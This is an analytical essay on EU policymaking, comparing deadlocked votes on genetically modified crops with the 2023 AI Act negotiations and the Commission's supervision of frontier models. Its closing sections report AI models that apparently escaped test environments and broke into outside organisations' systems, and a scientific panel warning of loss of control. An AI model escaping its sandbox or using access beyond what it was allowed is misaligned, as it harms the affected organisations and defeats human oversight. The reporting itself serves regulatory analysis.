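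Martinsen and Falkner provide a somewhat better measure because they start from what the Commission had proposed. During the 1990s, the EU dealt with almost all the social policy proposals left over from earlier decades. By 2009 it had about 80 binding laws on working conditions, health and safety, and equality. Even this measure may overstate the EU's success, because the Commission has little reason to propose a law that it expects governments to reject.

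It is also weak evidence of whether governments can correct an existing law, which is central to Scharpf's idea of a trap. Governments tightened the car limits repeatedly, but in 2011, some eighteen years after the EU limited working time, attempts to replace that law had still not succeeded.

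## Genetically modified crops and votes without a majority either way

Majority voting helped European governments agree on rules for cars and machinery. It has helped much less with genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists alter in the laboratory, for instance to make maize poisonous to insects. EU governments have voted on GM crops repeatedly since 2003 and have almost never reached a qualified majority for or against. The Commission has therefore had to decide alone, and it has tried several times to return some of the responsibility to the governments.

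### From application to "no opinion"

Nobody may sell or plant a GM crop in the EU without an authorisation, which lasts ten years. The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) explains how a company gets one. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU scientific agency, first assesses the risks to health and the environment. The Commission then drafts a decision, and a committee of officials from every member state votes on it.

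If there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, the result is "no opinion", and the Commission can send the draft to the appeal committee. If the appeal committee also delivers "no opinion", the decision returns to the Commission.

Abstentions make this result likely because they count towards neither side. Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2015), in *EU Member States’ Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*, found that France and Italy each abstained in at least 40 per cent of the first-stage votes. The two countries now have about 28 per cent of the EU's population. If both abstain, and Spain and one small country disagree with everyone else, neither side can reach the required 65 per cent of the population.

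After an inconclusive vote, the Commission may in most fields adopt its draft or drop it, but it has less choice with GM crops. A company cannot sell its product without permission, so EU law entitles the company to an answer within a reasonable time. The Commission also found that it could not justify an EU-wide ban on a product that EFSA considered safe. The law therefore favours approval after an inconclusive vote, but the crop stays off the market until the Commission acts. A crop awaiting renewal stays on the market, because its old authorisation continues until the renewal is decided.

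### The halt in approvals and the trade ruling

Governments did once agree, in 1998, when ten of the fifteen members voted to authorise MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, with one against and four abstaining. The following year Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. By the voting weights Smart and colleagues list, the five held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, and 26 were enough to block.

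Their votes alone could not have stopped approvals, because the procedure already let the Commission go ahead without a majority. But the Commission largely stopped putting applications to a vote, and the halt lasted until 2004.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay, and that bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, or whether the EU could require approval. The EU had already passed its new labelling rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in 2004, so the ruling did not end the halt, but it made another open-ended one legally risky.

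### Approvals without a majority

Smart and colleagues collected the results of 61 first-stage votes and 57 second-stage votes between December 2003 and early 2015. They found one qualified majority at the first stage and none at the second. The European Commission counted none at either stage. Such deadlock is rare elsewhere. Of the 1,908 votes that committees held across all fields of EU policy in 2014, only 46 ended in "no opinion".

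The pattern continued in 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the Commission adopted ten decisions on GM food and feed that year, five of them authorising new products. None of the ten had a majority at either stage. On other matters, the committees on health and food safety gave 1,066 favourable opinions that year and no unfavourable ones. The Parliament passed non-binding resolutions against seven of the ten GM decisions. Greens/EFA's *Thirty six objections and counting*, published by a party group that opposes the approvals, counted 36 earlier objections from December 2015 onwards.

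By 2015 the EU had approved 61 GM crops for import and processing, but it had authorised only three GM plants for cultivation since 1990, and only MON 810 was still authorised. It grew on 1.5 per cent of the EU's maize land, nearly all of it in Spain. According to the European Commission's figures, government support for cultivation had fallen since 1998.

| Vote on cultivation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
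|---|---|---|---|---|
| MON 810 maize, 1998 | 10 | 1 | 4 | Majority in favour |
| Amflora potato, 2007 | 10 | 11 | 6 | No opinion |
| Maize 1507 and maize Bt11, 2009 | 6 | 12 | 7 | No opinion |
| Maize 1507, 2014 (informal vote) | 5 | 19 | 4 | No opinion |

In 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application for maize 1507. The Commission did not approve the crop even after that ruling and the inconclusive vote of 2014.

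The voting rule may not have changed which products reached the market. More governments usually support a food or feed approval than oppose it, and the Commission grants it. For cultivation, opponents have outnumbered supporters since 2007, and the Commission has mostly held back from approving it. A simple majority of governments might well have made much the same choices. But the rule did prolong the wait and let governments avoid responsibility for the decisions. Smart and colleagues consider the delays harmful because society goes without a crop's benefits and differences between EU and foreign approvals disrupt trade. A government that doubts EFSA's assessment would see the delay as protection.

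The deadlock also does not fit Scharpf's theory well, since the governments did not need to be nearly unanimous. Their positions were far apart and hardly moved. Smart and colleagues tested how well various facts explained the second-stage votes, using a measure of fit on which zero means that the facts explain nothing. The voting country alone gave a score of 0.44. Adding the year, the type of crop, its new trait, its intended use and the developer's home region raised it only to 0.47. Other research they cite links the votes to public fear of GM products, the importance of farming and organic farming, and the minister's party. With positions this stable, a second vote a few weeks after the first was unlikely to change much.

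### Returning cultivation to the member states

In 2015 a new directive let each EU member state ban the cultivation of an authorised crop in all or part of its territory, instead of settling the question for the whole EU. The government first asks for that territory to be excluded from the authorisation and need not give a reason. If the company that applied for the authorisation does not object within 30 days, the exclusion takes effect. If it does object, the government can still impose a ban but must justify it on grounds such as farming policy or land use. The government may not rely on a risk to health or the environment that EFSA has already assessed.

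Most governments used this opt-out. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017) reports that 19 of the 28 member states had excluded all or part of their territory. European Biotechnology's *EU nations go on blocking GM crops* gives 17, probably because it leaves out Belgium and the United Kingdom, where only some regions opted out. The Netherlands opted out too, although it had supported every crop in the second-stage votes, so a government could evidently consider a crop safe enough for the EU and still not want it grown on its own territory.

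The directive resolved much of the dispute. Nine governments had previously banned MON 810 under emergency clauses that require scientific evidence of a serious risk, which was often not their real objection. The directive let them use a procedure that fitted their reasons, while Spanish farmers could go on planting the maize. Only eight of the then 27 member states had ever tried GM farming, according to Poli (2017), in *The Member States’ Long and Winding Road to Partial Regulatory Autonomy*.

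In February 2026 the EU's highest court upheld the procedure behind Italy's ban on growing MON 810 maize. The case involved an Italian farmer who was fined and ordered to destroy his plants after growing the maize despite the ban. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified* (2026) explains that a ban on growing does not restrict the free movement of goods, because companies can still import products containing the maize and consumers can still buy them.

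But the directive did not end the deadlock over EU-wide approvals. Supporters had hoped that governments would stop blocking a crop once they could keep it out of their own fields. In January 2017 the committee voted on renewing MON 810 and on authorising maize 1507 and Bt11, and again reached no majority on any of them. Somewhat more governments were in favour than in 2014, so the opt-out may have softened a few positions. CAP Reform recalculated the votes without the United Kingdom, which had consistently supported approvals, and still got "no opinion". Smart and colleagues had predicted that the deadlock would continue, because votes depended much more on the country than on the crop.

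### Failed reforms and a new law on gene editing

In April 2015 the Commission proposed extending the exit to GM food and feed, so that a government could ban their use at home if the ban was compatible with the internal market. This condition was harder to meet than for cultivation, because a ban on using an imported product obstructs trade. Imports, mainly of soya from countries that grow GM varieties, met over 60 per cent of the EU's need for plant protein. According to the legislative record on Parltrack, members of the Parliament feared that a less reliable supply would harm livestock farming, and the Parliament rejected the proposal that October.

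In February 2017 the Commission proposed publishing how each government voted in the appeal committee, allowing a further round with ministers present, and leaving abstentions out of the count. Mühlböck and Tosun (2017), in *How EU member states have tried (and failed) to reach agreement*, trace this proposal partly to the GM deadlock.

The change to abstentions could have reversed results. Germany, Belgium, Portugal and the Czech Republic abstained on maize 1507 in 2014. By the population shares in Smart and colleagues' data, the 19 governments that voted against the crop represented about 53 per cent of the EU's people, too few for a qualified majority. If the four abstainers had been left out of the count, the opponents' share would have been about 68 per cent and the EU would have rejected the crop.

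The voting reform never got the approval it needed from the Parliament and the Council. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Maastricht University's *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (2025) reports. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) lists both the reform and the food and feed opt-out. The reform's failure fits Scharpf's account better than the votes on crops do. Governments that could abstain and leave the blame to the Commission had little reason to adopt a rule that would stop them from doing so.

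A regulation adopted in June 2026 gives some newer crops another way around the committee. Gene-editing methods can change a plant's own genes without adding any from an unrelated species. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the GM rules covered plants made this way, so they too needed authorisation. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that the new regulation divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, but excludes those that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. Once a developer has shown that a plant qualifies, the plant is exempt from most of the GM rules, although seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use it.

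Category 2 covers all other gene-edited plants. They still need an authorisation, and member states may still ban their cultivation. According to the European Commission, the regulation will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old rules cover all gene-edited plants. The governments reached a majority on a general law after failing for two decades to reach one on individual crops. They did so by exempting many new plants from the vote, and they left the voting procedure unchanged for the rest.

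### Whether a country could keep out a model's risks

The AI Act uses the same kind of committee for some of its detailed rules, but not to approve models. Frontier models need no authorisation, so if the Commission does not act, a model stays on the market, whereas a new GM crop stays off it. The GM experience would be more relevant if the EU introduced a licence for frontier models and had governments vote on each one. A model could then wait for years like maize 1507, or the Commission could approve it without the governments' support. Deadlock would not be certain, though, because committees in other fields rarely end in "no opinion", and governments may hold less fixed views on AI than on GM crops.

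If governments did disagree persistently, they might want an opt-out like the 2015 one for GM crops. This would be reasonable where the harm depends on local use. A country could forbid its schools, police or employers to use a certain model without affecting anyone else's. It can also obstruct access to an online service. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about a month. Some people will get round such a block, but national bans on GM crops are imperfect too, because pollen crosses borders. The 2015 directive requires countries that grow GM crops to prevent contamination of neighbours that ban them.

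The case against national bans is that they would give residents little protection from the risks for which the AI Act singles out frontier models. Someone in one country could use a model to attack a hospital's computers in another, or to help make a biological weapon. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy the model and run it elsewhere. A ban might reduce misuse by people at home, but residents would still be exposed to misuse from everywhere else.

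The opt-out for crops was also designed to let governments differ only on grounds other than safety. The EU kept a single system for assessing health and environmental risk, which the European Commission defended as the best way to give everyone in the EU the same protection. If AI rules followed the same design, governments could set their own rules on AI in classrooms or workplaces, but they would still have to decide together, or let the Commission decide, whether a model is too dangerous to release.

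## The 2023 negotiation over general-purpose AI models

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy came out against binding duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Less than three weeks later, negotiators for the Council and the Parliament agreed on such duties, and in February 2024 all 27 governments endorsed them. The EU's three largest members had dropped their opposition within three months, whereas governments' positions on GM crops had barely moved in two decades.

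### Two drafts, before and after ChatGPT

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI according to its use. A program that screened job applicants would face strict requirements, while most other programs would face few or none. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting, described the proposal in *EU AI Act* (2025) as 99 per cent product legislation. The proposal fitted general-purpose AI poorly because a model that can do many things has no single use to classify it by.

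The member governments were the first to try to close this gap. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) records that their ambassadors unanimously agreed on a text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under this text, if a general-purpose system could be used for a high-risk purpose, such as hiring, its provider would have to meet certain requirements for high-risk systems. An implementing act would later specify how those requirements applied, so that the governments would "keep the final say". Providers that ruled out all high-risk uses in good faith would be exempt.

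So France, Germany and Italy had already accepted binding rules on general-purpose AI before anyone knew what the rules would require. German industry objected at once. In its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), Bitkom, an association of technology companies, opposed covering general-purpose AI at all. It also considered the requirements too important to leave to an implementing act.

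The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (GALA, 2023). ChatGPT was famous by then, and members wanted to regulate the underlying models as well as the products. They called these "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks (Inside Privacy, *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models*, 2023). The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI models".

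The Parliament's draft would have required a company to document how it had managed risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law before releasing any foundation model. According to CMS's *AI Act* (2023), this applied even to open-source models, which anyone may download and change. The Parliament also wanted more testing of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* says that companies would probably have had to withdraw models such as GPT-3 if the draft had already been in force.

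### The breakdown in November

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the governments. By autumn the talks were moving towards two tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. On 7 November the presidency proposed that the Commission alone enforce the model rules. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) adds that the most powerful models were to be examined by "red teams", testers who attack a model as an enemy would.

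Two days later, governments in the Council's telecommunications working group opposed any regulation of foundation models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that the Parliament's representatives left a negotiating session on 10 November because Spain, which held the Council presidency, had no clear mandate. Kai Zenner, who was in the room as an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, recalled thinking that the Act had perhaps a 0 or 10 per cent chance of passing, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

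Italy, France and Germany then set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They welcomed the Act as a whole but opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and rejected the two tiers. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The only compulsory element was a model card, a document in which the developer describes a model's capabilities, limits and test results. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first. After an observation period, the EU could introduce them if developers had repeatedly broken the codes without correcting the problem, but it would first have to study what had gone wrong.

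Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called this opposition a U-turn. It was a U-turn from the governments' 2022 vote, although that vote concerned AI systems with a high-risk use and left the content of the rules open.

### What each government wanted

France and Germany led the opposition, arguing that the rules would hurt their own AI companies. Mistral, a French start-up founded in 2023, and Germany's Aleph Alpha were both developing foundation models and lobbied against strict rules for them. France also did not want Europe to depend on American models.

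In Germany's coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the Liberals, two ministers handled the subject: Robert Habeck, the economy minister and a Green, and Volker Wissing, the digital minister and a Liberal. DailyAI quotes Wissing's view that Europe had to regulate "the applications and not the technology" to compete with the best. The joint paper also committed Habeck's ministry, so the German position did not come from the business-friendly Liberals alone. If the ministers had disagreed, Germany would probably have abstained, as its coalitions often do in the Council.

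Italy's reasons are harder to establish. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed all three governments' position to pressure from domestic AI companies, but accounts of the dispute mention no Italian equivalent of Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The best evidence of Italy's reasons is the paper's general argument that Europe needed its own competitors and that the danger came from how people used a model.

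The governments opposed tiers even though a stricter tier for the largest models would have spared small European developers. Mistral's first model had 7 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the company would have had to train a model of that size on about 240 trillion tokens to reach the final law's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The governments may have expected their companies to build much larger models soon. They may also have feared that the EU would extend a strict tier once it existed.

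### Why the three largest countries needed a fourth

In 2023 Germany had about 84 million inhabitants, France 68 million and Italy 59 million. Together they had 211 million of the EU's 448 million inhabitants, or 47 per cent. The other 24 governments represented 53 per cent, so they could not reach the 65 per cent that a qualified majority normally requires.

Even so, the three could not block the Act by themselves because of the four-country minimum. They needed one more government, of any size, to vote against it or abstain.

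They probably had a good chance of finding one. Gstrein and colleagues list Spain among the governments that challenged the Parliament's approach, although Spain had to broker the compromise. Table.Media reported on 21 November that a qualified majority for binding model rules was not in sight. The presidency was also unlikely to try to outvote the three largest members on a law it wanted them to apply.

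But the three governments depended on one another. Germany and France alone had 34 per cent of the EU's population, just short of the 35 per cent they needed. France and Italy alone had 28 per cent and would have needed at least two more governments with about 30 million people between them.

### The compromise and the December agreement

According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission offered a text that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. The presidency sent its own version to the governments on 28 November. It assured them in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) that the model rules contained "only very limited obligations".

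A model would fall into the stricter tier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations or it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. President Biden's executive order on AI had used the same 10²⁶ figure a month earlier. The presidency also took up the idea of codes, now called codes of practice, and promised in a footnote to mention model cards in the preamble. But legal duties would back these codes. A company that did not follow an approved code would have to show the Commission another adequate way to comply, and the Commission could fine it, though the presidency left the maximum percentage for fines blank.

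The final round of talks began on 6 December. By early the next morning, the negotiators had provisionally agreed on the rules for general-purpose models, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Disputes over police use of AI delayed agreement on the rest of the act until 8 December. Gstrein and colleagues describe the talks as a 36-hour marathon.

| Text | Covered | Main duties | Testing | Enforcement | Penalties |
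|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that could serve a high-risk use | High-risk requirements, to be adapted by implementing act | Provider checks its own compliance | National authorities | National fines within the Act's limits |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Managing risks, documentation, registration | Every model, before release | National authorities, with an EU office to coordinate | National fines within the Act's limits |
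| Three governments, November 2023 | All foundation models, in one tier | Model cards, codes of conduct | Results go on the model card | A governance body could check the cards | None at first |
| Presidency, 28 November 2023 | All general-purpose models; stricter tier above 10²⁶ operations or 10,000 business users | Documentation, copyright policy, marking of AI content; in the stricter tier also risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Every model | Commission | Commission fines, maximum left open |
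| Final law, 2024 | All general-purpose models; stricter tier above 10²⁵ operations or by designation | Documentation, copyright policy; in the stricter tier also risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Stricter tier only, including adversarial testing | Commission | Commission fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The rules for the largest models became stricter in three ways between the presidency's text and the final law. First, the threshold for training computation fell from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. This probably decided whether GPT-4, the most famous model of the time, would qualify through its computation alone. The legal scholar Ho Chih-hsing points out in TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU's AI Act* that GPT-4 counts as a systemic-risk model under the final threshold, but outside estimates put its training well below the earlier one.

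Adversarial testing also returned. The presidency had included it on 7 November but left it out of the duties it listed three weeks later. The Commission gained the power to change the threshold by delegated act. The presidency had intended to insist on an implementing act, because that would give the governments more influence.

The rules became lighter for smaller models. The presidency had wanted companies to evaluate every general-purpose model, but the final law requires this only for models in the stricter tier. Article 53 also exempts open-source models outside that tier from the main documentation duties. The exemption suited Mistral, which had published its first models openly. But the presidency had asked the governments whether they "could accept" such an exemption, which suggests that someone other than the governments had requested it.

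The governments still had to approve the agreement. In December President Macron complained that Europe was regulating more strictly than its competitors. Germany announced at the end of January that it would vote in favour, and on 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text. The Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May.

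### Whether the result was a lowest common denominator

The three governments accepted legal duties, a stricter tier and a central authority that can test a model, fine its developer and order its withdrawal. They had rejected two tiers outright and had wanted to put off any decision on penalties until after an observation period. A lowest-common-denominator agreement would have looked much like their joint paper, with model cards, one tier and no fines.

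For most models, the final law is weaker than the Parliament's text because developers do not have to assess risks before release or register the model in an EU database. On the day of the provisional agreement, the law professor Philipp Hacker, in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023), called the rules for all models relatively harmless and those for systemic-risk models more demanding. Even developers of systemic-risk models may do the adversarial testing themselves, because *Recital 114* allows either internal or independent testing.

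In other respects, the final law goes further than the Parliament's proposal, which left enforcement largely to national authorities. Those authorities would have struggled to examine a frontier model on their own.

The final law is also stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the governments' own 2022 position. It covers models directly, which the 2022 text did not. But it has no equivalent of the governments' plan to apply an adapted version of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes. A company supplying a chatbot that employers might use for hiring could have faced heavier duties under the 2022 text than it does now.

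### What moved the three governments

The drafts show which words changed, but no public record shows why each government agreed. The codes of practice are the clearest concession to the three governments, which had asked for codes and model cards. The presidency's text contained both. The codes also postponed the argument over what companies would have to do, and companies could help write them.

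The tiers probably also helped persuade the governments, despite their stated objection, because the final version required little of smaller developers. The threshold cannot have persuaded them, since it was changed to their disadvantage in the last days of the negotiation.

The default condition may have mattered more than any of these concessions. Suppose, on the strictness scale used earlier, that the three governments wanted model rules of 1 and the Parliament wanted 8. If failure to agree had only meant no model rules, the governments should have refused anything above 2. But the Parliament insisted on rules for models, so a refusal put the whole AI Act at risk, and the three had said in their paper that they wanted the Act. Without it, member states could have passed differing national laws on AI, a danger the governments had cited in their 2022 text as a reason for common rules.

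The parliamentary elections due in June 2024 made this threat more credible, because a law that missed the deadline would have had to wait for new negotiators. At the end, the isolation of France and Italy probably mattered most. Once Germany had decided to vote in favour, the two countries were far short of a blocking minority, and objecting would have lost them goodwill without stopping the law.

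### Explanations for the final rules

Veto power explains much about the form of the rules but less about their substance. The presidency softened its text within three weeks of the revolt, and in its note it asked the governments at each point what they could accept, but the tiers and the fines survived.

Many critics blamed company lobbying, including Jascha Bareis in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), published just before the final talks. Lobbying is a good explanation for the position of France and Germany, which openly cited their companies' interests, but a poorer one for the outcome. Bitkom had failed to keep general-purpose AI out of the governments' 2022 text, and in 2023 the companies did not get the self-regulation they wanted. The companies also had different interests. A high threshold for the stricter tier would help a small European developer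 against its American rivals, whereas no model rules at all would help both.

Mazzini, who left the Commission in 2024, puts more weight on ChatGPT and the rush that followed. The interview summarised in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes "enormous time pressure" and a fear of apocalyptic scenarios. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and in September the Commission's president warned that AI might cause human extinction. The terms of the Commission and the Parliament were due to end in 2024, and lawmakers wanted a law to show voters. They therefore added a chapter on models to a nearly finished bill instead of starting a separate one. Mazzini told TVBS News that the chapter would not have existed without ChatGPT.

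The dates only partly support this account. The governments had agreed to regulate general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out, but their rules concerned products with a high-risk use. The idea that a very capable model could be dangerous in itself, whatever its use, entered the negotiations after its release. Mazzini is also a strong critic of the Act and has called for the EU to stop it or change it substantially. In Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, Mazzini complains that the Parliament and the Council kept adding obligations instead of refining the ones they had.

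Time pressure explains why the rules are vague better than it explains how strict they are. A deadline pushes both sides to settle, so it could equally have forced the Parliament to accept self-regulation. The side with more to lose from a failed Act has to concede more. The Parliament had invested heavily in the Act, but so had the Spanish presidency, which wanted an agreement before its term ended in December.

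The three governments' stated reason, that nobody knew which rules would work, had some merit. In 2023 developers had no agreed method for testing whether a model was dangerous, and computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Experts also disagreed about which risks came from the models themselves. Yet uncertainty had not stopped the same governments from accepting requirements in 2022 before anyone had written them. The difference may be that the 2022 text gave them a vote on the details, while the Parliament wanted to put the duties directly into the law.

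The negotiators dealt with the uncertainty by leaving much of the law's content for later. They agreed that developers of the largest models must test them and reduce their risks, but did not settle how much testing was enough or what level of risk was acceptable. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models*, thought this kept the law flexible but saw problems in tying systemic risk to a model's capability, and warned that supervising advanced models would take substantial resources. Mazzini similarly complained that the Act left essential details to the codes of practice.

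## Supervision of frontier models by the Commission alone

The Commission alone decides cases against companies that develop general-purpose models, so no government can hold one up, although a minority of governments can hold up a change to the AI Act. This is Scharpf's supranational-hierarchical mode. It avoids the joint-decision trap by delegation, because the governments agreed once on who should decide and do not have to agree again in each case.

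They had practical reasons to delegate. Few companies build frontier models, and most national authorities could not afford the specialists needed to examine one. The EU had also tried relying on national authorities in data protection, where the authority of the country in which a company has its European headquarters leads the case. Many American technology companies chose Ireland, and other authorities complained for years that Irish decisions came too slowly.

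### From a question to a fine

Until August 2026 the AI Office depended on what companies chose to tell it. In spring 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the Parliament that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

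A case usually starts with a request for information. The Commission can fine a company for a false or misleading answer, even if the model complies with the Act. If documents are not enough, the Commission can test the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for the model's weights and source code, for access to the computers that host the model, and for the means to change the model's internal state during a test. It may ask for every kind of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Outside experts may carry out the tests, once the Commission has checked their ties to the company and its competitors.

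The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. To impose a fine, it must open formal proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. According to the full text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct, and any step in its investigation interrupts that period.

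In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates. A company can challenge the Commission's decisions before the Court of Justice, which can annul a decision and can lower or raise a fine.

### The scientific panel and the AI Board

An outside scientific panel advises the Commission on frontier models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most are academics, and they serve for two years. Each member state must have between one and three nationals on the panel, but the members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

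The panel can start a case but not decide one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority of members can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. A third of the members (20 of 60) can ask the Office to demand information from a company, though the Office may refuse. National authorities can also call on the panel, so a small country can get expert help with the AI systems it supervises itself.

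Governments can give their views in the AI Board, which the AI Office consults before it evaluates a model. A government that opposes an investigation can object there and try to persuade the others, but the AI Office could legally go ahead with the evaluation even if all 27 governments objected.

### How the code of practice filled in the law

The code of practice supplied much of the detail that Article 55 leaves open, without new legislation. The AI Office organised the work, and thirteen independent experts led the drafting. More than 1,000 participants contributed, including model developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out in July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties took effect.

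The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for those with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter must always examine four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- humans losing control of a model

The company sets levels of risk in advance for each danger and states which it considers acceptable. It may not go ahead with a model whose risks exceed the acceptable levels. When it releases a model, it must give the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity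 breach, the company must submit its first report on the breach within five days.

Unlike the Act, the code therefore includes a point at which a company must stop. But the company chooses that point itself, and the AI Office can only question whether the choice was reasonable.

The drafts became shorter and gave companies more discretion. The first draft named six dangers, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final code lists neither of these separately. Companies must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to conclude that a risk is not systemic. The safety chapter also shrank from sixteen commitments in the third draft to ten in the final code, partly because some were merged.

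*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

After Meta refused to sign, the code still applied to the others, which a veto would have prevented, and Meta remained bound by the Act's duties. Companies still had some bargaining power over the text, since a code that hardly anyone signed would have been of little use to the AI Office.

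### The first inquiries

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three outside organisations. The Commission's power to fine model developers was about to take effect, and an association of small European technology companies complained to Soares that Europe's response to the first incident had been "silence".

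The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Virkkunen confirmed them on 29 August, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis. It reports that more than thirty companies received requests, though the Commission has not published a list. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

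In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

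According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. Its members warned Virkkunen that leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. They also said that more capable models tended to drift further from what their designers intended.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had also asked whether the intrusions affected any organisation based in the EU.

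Delegation made a quick start possible. The AI Office took less than four weeks to send its first requests for information, whereas some applications to grow GM crops went without a decision for more than a decade. But requesting information is easier than enforcing the rules. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not announced a finding against any model developer, so it is too early to tell whether it will use its stronger powers.

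### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The two companies may have a good defence. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that the Commission could evaluate models before release, but lawyers dispute this.

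Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He argued that its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it would be a stretch to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, answered that the AI Office would not police testing as such, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the intrusion affected customers in the EU.

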